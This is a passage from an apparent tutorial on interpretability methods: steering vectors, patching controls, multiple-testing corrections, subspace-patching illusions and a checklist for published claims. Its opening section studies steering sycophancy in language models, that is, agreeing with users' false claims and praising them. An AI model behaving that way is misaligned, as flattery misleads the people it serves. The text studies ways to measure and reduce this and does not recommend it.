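|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims (increased) | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
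| Agreeing with true claims (reduced) | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praising the user (increased) | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The side effects look very small, but the test could hardly have detected some of those between the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Adding a vector that increased agreement in general would therefore raise false agreement but could hardly raise true agreement. Subtracting it would lower true agreement but could hardly lower false agreement, which was already close to zero. A single agreement vector could therefore produce much the same results.

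Two other experiments provide better evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer each behaviour after projecting out the directions for the other two, which would be difficult if all three shared one direction. They also tested Qwen3-30B on questions about common misconceptions, where it initially agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time. Steering false agreement changed it about 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and the ratio for true agreement was 2.9.

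False and true agreement separated less clearly in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief. Steering false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering true agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

These results are compatible with the large side effects that Sharma and colleagues found, since categories of refusal share a decision to refuse, while praise and agreement can occur independently. Validation data for an intervention against sycophancy should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong. If all the users are wrong, the intervention strength that seems best could be one that makes the model disagree with everyone.

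## Checking what a successful intervention shows

An intervention can change a model's behaviour without working for the reason researchers give. For example, one meant to reduce sycophancy might make the model disagree with everyone.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about where a behaviour is located, because changes elsewhere might work equally well. They trained a separate steering vector for every layer and token position of GPT-2 XL. The vectors pointed in different directions each time they repeated the training, so no single run could have identified a unique direction for the task. In GPT-2 small, steering vectors were also much less effective on test prompts than on training prompts, which suggests overfitting.

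### Controls and the explanations they test

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Change random heads from the same layers | Any heads at that depth would have the same effect |
| Change heads with equally large outputs, or add random directions of equal norm | The effect comes from the size of the disturbance |
| Recompute the direction with shuffled labels | The procedure finds a working direction for any split of the prompts |
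| Test on held-out prompts, ideally with new templates | The intervention depends on the wording of the original prompts |
| Measure unrelated tasks | The intervention affects the model in general |
| Patch from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch carries the answer, not the computation |
| Patch from a prompt with the same computation but different details | The patch carries general context |
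| Patch a prompt's own activations back into it | The patching code itself disturbs the model |

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) used the equal-norm control on Gemma 2 2B, which normally wraps JSON data in Markdown code fences. Adding one direction to the residual stream removed the fences on every query, while none of 100 random directions of equal norm did, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

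Measuring an intervention's effect on unrelated tasks can overturn a claim that looks well supported. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke found a head in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed specific to arithmetic. Zeroing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.258 on arithmetic questions and by at most 0.088 on other types. But when the model wrote out its answers, zeroing the head lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 on other questions, mostly those about clock times.

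The same-answer control weakened another of Quirke's findings. Four SVD directions in a different Qwen head seemed to represent selecting an item by its place in an order, such as the largest number or the earliest date. Adding this signal to a later layer made the answer from the source prompt about 25% more probable. However, prompts with the same answer but a different computation could produce a similar shift. The intervention also changed none of the answers on ten questions where the model was nearly undecided.

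### Correcting for a search over many heads

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows something similar for language models. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, and correlates each principal component in each layer with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

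Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one at a 5% threshold would produce about 51 false positives if no head mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00005. A shuffling test requires at least 20,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

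$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

then accepts the first $k$ results. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results at or below $q$. Suppose five heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. With $q=0.05$, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts three heads. Bonferroni accepts only the first.

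Tests on different heads are rarely independent. A researcher can account for this by shuffling the prompt labels, recomputing every head's effect and recording the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the best result would be by chance. The top head's measured effect is still probably an overestimate, because chance variation in the prompts used for selection helped it rank first. The researcher should measure the effect again on new prompts.

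These corrections address chance, but untrained networks can also produce large, repeatable effects. A probe on the random BERT model predicts sentiment better than guessing, presumably because words like "awful" and "wonderful" still have different vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. Researchers can also randomise a single block to see where the structure appears, or use a partly trained copy to see when it appears. They can also compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layer. In Quirke's SVD audit, the random heads matched the selected ones.

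### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke asked whether a head that matters for a computation carries that computation in a form that works in another prompt. He studied three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and five types of question, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. He used four tests:

1. Necessity: does zeroing the head damage this type of question more than the others?
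2. Decodability: can a simple classifier read the type of question, or the requested operation, from the head's output?
3. Repair: after zeroing the head, does restoring its original activations in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Transfer: does copying its activations into a prompt that requests a different operation make the model switch operations?

Many heads did well on the first three tests. The experiments covered 18 combinations of model and question type, including factual questions as a control. In 13 of these, removing a set of five heads clearly affected that question type more than the others. Classifiers using the selected sets of heads identified the question type with 76% to 93% accuracy.

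Zeroing five heads in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other question type was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activations at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing that head.

Quirke then copied this head's activations from a source prompt that asked the model to add hours into one that asked it to subtract them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, so its probability more than tripled. In a control where both prompts requested the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Impossible answers in the right format also became more probable. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

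This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it receives only the tokens and their positions, with nothing yet computed from them.

The other heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 | The control rose more |
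| Llama, properties of numbers | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 | A control had a similar effect |

Two sets of five Mistral heads failed as well. These results are good evidence that a head can pass the first three tests without carrying a reusable operation on its own. The heads may still help select the operation. If other heads in the receiving prompt still signal "subtract", changing one or even five heads may not override them. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved requests between prompts, but they copied the queries of 79 filter heads together. Testing larger groups would help distinguish these explanations.

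### What the positive controls prove

A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke therefore tried to transfer information that he knew the model could use. He averaged Qwen's activations on worked examples of a comparison task to get a direction, called a function vector, and added it to prompts that didn't specify the task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But when he added the same vector to prompts that explicitly specified the opposite comparison, it never changed the outcome.

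The method can therefore supply missing information about a task. The head tests were harder because the receiving prompt always specified a different operation. This control doesn't show that the method could override that operation.

A second positive control did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract numbers, keeping only the last digit. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact representation of the requested operation in its residual stream. Adding a direction there raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%. The most effective random direction of equal norm reached 33%, so comparing the result with zero would have overstated how specific the effect was to the chosen direction. The other two runs were inconclusive because no strong compact representation formed.

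This control shows only that overriding is possible in the residual stream of one tiny model. The method might still miss an operation carried by attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the failed transfers don't rule out such heads.

The full transfer test, with matched controls, covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation type. Each computation type has only 25 questions with fixed templates, and the head results lack complete confidence intervals and corrections for multiple testing.

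Quirke did apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a later experiment on residual-stream directions. He gave Qwen problems such as (a ± b) × c, for which a classifier could easily tell addition from subtraction. Adding the direction that separated them produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 32 extends to 10.9%, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one. In one of the two sets of trials, the intervention barely changed the output, which makes that zero weaker evidence.

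### Patches that use an inactive pathway

A subspace patch copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the activation from another prompt and $v$ is a unit vector, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v^{\top}h'-v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Its example is a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always $x$, carried by the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

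Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the third value. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output. The patch works because it uses the variation in the first value, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer, and another in the residual stream, to make the model respond as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

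| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the name-mover heads. All three patches in the residual stream had similar effects, which supports the claim that the direction carries information about name order. In the MLP layer, patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, so the direction's large effect doesn't reflect what the layer normally contributes. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

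MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden space have no effect on the layer's output. A single head's output before $W_O$ has 64 dimensions, and $W_O$ normally preserves all of them. Later layers may still not use some of what the head writes, so the check is worth doing for heads too.

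### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree that these results are illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a valid direction will often include some of that variation. Their example is the third value in the tiny network, which carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of its direction reduces the patch's effect to 20%, so the test would wrongly reject it.

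This example depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to a unit vector, as the patching formula requires, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the calculation gives the opposite result. However, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test after rescaling, because only one direction can affect the network's single output. The network is therefore too simple to settle whether the test works.

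Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that removing nearly half of the right name's lead is still a large effect for one component, since several such components together could change the predicted name.

Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole activation is a useful check. If only the subspace patch works, the model may normally cancel the subspace's effect or never use that pathway. Sun and colleagues' study of persuasion passes this check for Llama, where the two patches had similar effects.

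### Summaries that fail on new data

Researchers often check a PCA or SVD summary by keeping only the leading components and testing whether the model still gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show that a summary can pass this check on familiar data and fail on new data.

In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the head in the second layer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers applied SVD to this head's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and kept four directions. When the arrangement of brackets was familiar, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified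 model often made different predictions.

The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which seems to have been enough for easier sequences. Someone who relied on the summary would have underestimated what the model could do. A simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

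Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code, and reduced one head's queries and keys at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. The simplified model's agreement with the original differed most between Java and other programming languages when they simplified a head that appears to help copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated names that the original model predicted correctly, the two models agreed 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in other languages. There was no clear drop in agreement on Java code with deeper nesting, so a simplification can generalise to one kind of new input and fail on another.

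These models are tiny, but Lieberum and colleagues' results suggest that large models can have the same problem. In Chinchilla, three components worked less well once the answer letters changed. One likely cause is that PCA drops low-variance features even when the model needs them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small network needed only two principal components to identify an easy feature perfectly, but at least four to do better than chance on a harder one.

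According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), PCA did worse than most other methods on recent benchmarks for steering and detecting concepts, but it sometimes beats sparse autoencoders at locating information.

### Detecting a behaviour without controlling it

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe on the residual stream perfectly separated the questions about real entities from those about invented ones, even on questions left out of its training. A probe on the output of a single head in layer 9 also separated them perfectly.

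The difference between the average activations for invented and real entities gave another perfect detector. If this direction controlled how the model responds to uncertainty, adding it should have made the model more cautious. Instead, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the output weights for typical opening words. Their detection direction contrasts words such as "Unfortunately" with words such as "The", while their refusal direction contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 in this model and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02.

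Steering can still work when the cosine similarity is low, because many directions can separate the same two groups. The two detectors for invented entities, for example, had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. A more direct test is whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it. The direction that removed the JSON fences detected them almost perfectly, but the refusal direction was a much weaker detector of invented entities, scoring about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing.

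Rotating the hand-picked detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction seemed to help. On questions about plausible-sounding invented facts, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no intervention, not with the original direction. In an earlier trial that compared the two, the model refused 18 of 20 questions about invented entities with the rotated direction and 17 with the original.

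The rotation may therefore contribute little, and the hand-picked detection direction may steer fairly well on its own. The difference-of-means direction is stronger evidence that detection doesn't guarantee control, because it detected invented entities perfectly but made the behaviour worse.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions follow the order of an investigation, from the raw trace to the intervention:

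1. Which activations did the researchers record, at which tokens and on which prompts? Do these suit the claim?
2. Did they use enough independent prompts for the number of dimensions, and keep some prompts for the final test?
3. Do the components still follow the claimed property when prompt length, format and answer vary separately? Do random heads from the same layer show the same structure?
4. If the claim relies on similarity or overlap, what would unrelated heads or tasks score?
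5. If the claim is that heads are redundant, did the researchers ablate them together as well as separately?
6. How many heads, layers and directions did they try? Did they correct for the search and measure the winner again on new prompts?
7. Does the intervention work better than random heads from the same layers and random directions of equal norm?
8. What happens to unrelated tasks, and to cases where the original behaviour was correct?
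9. If they patched a subspace, does patching the whole activation have a similar effect?
10. Does the effect carry over to new templates and tasks, and does it exceed the same-answer and same-computation controls? Does the model's answer change, or only its probabilities?
11. If the intervention failed, did a positive control show that the method could have succeeded in the same setting?
12. Does the conclusion match the test? A probe can support "the information is readable here", and an ablation can support "the model needs this head on these prompts". "This head carries the operation" also requires a successful transfer.
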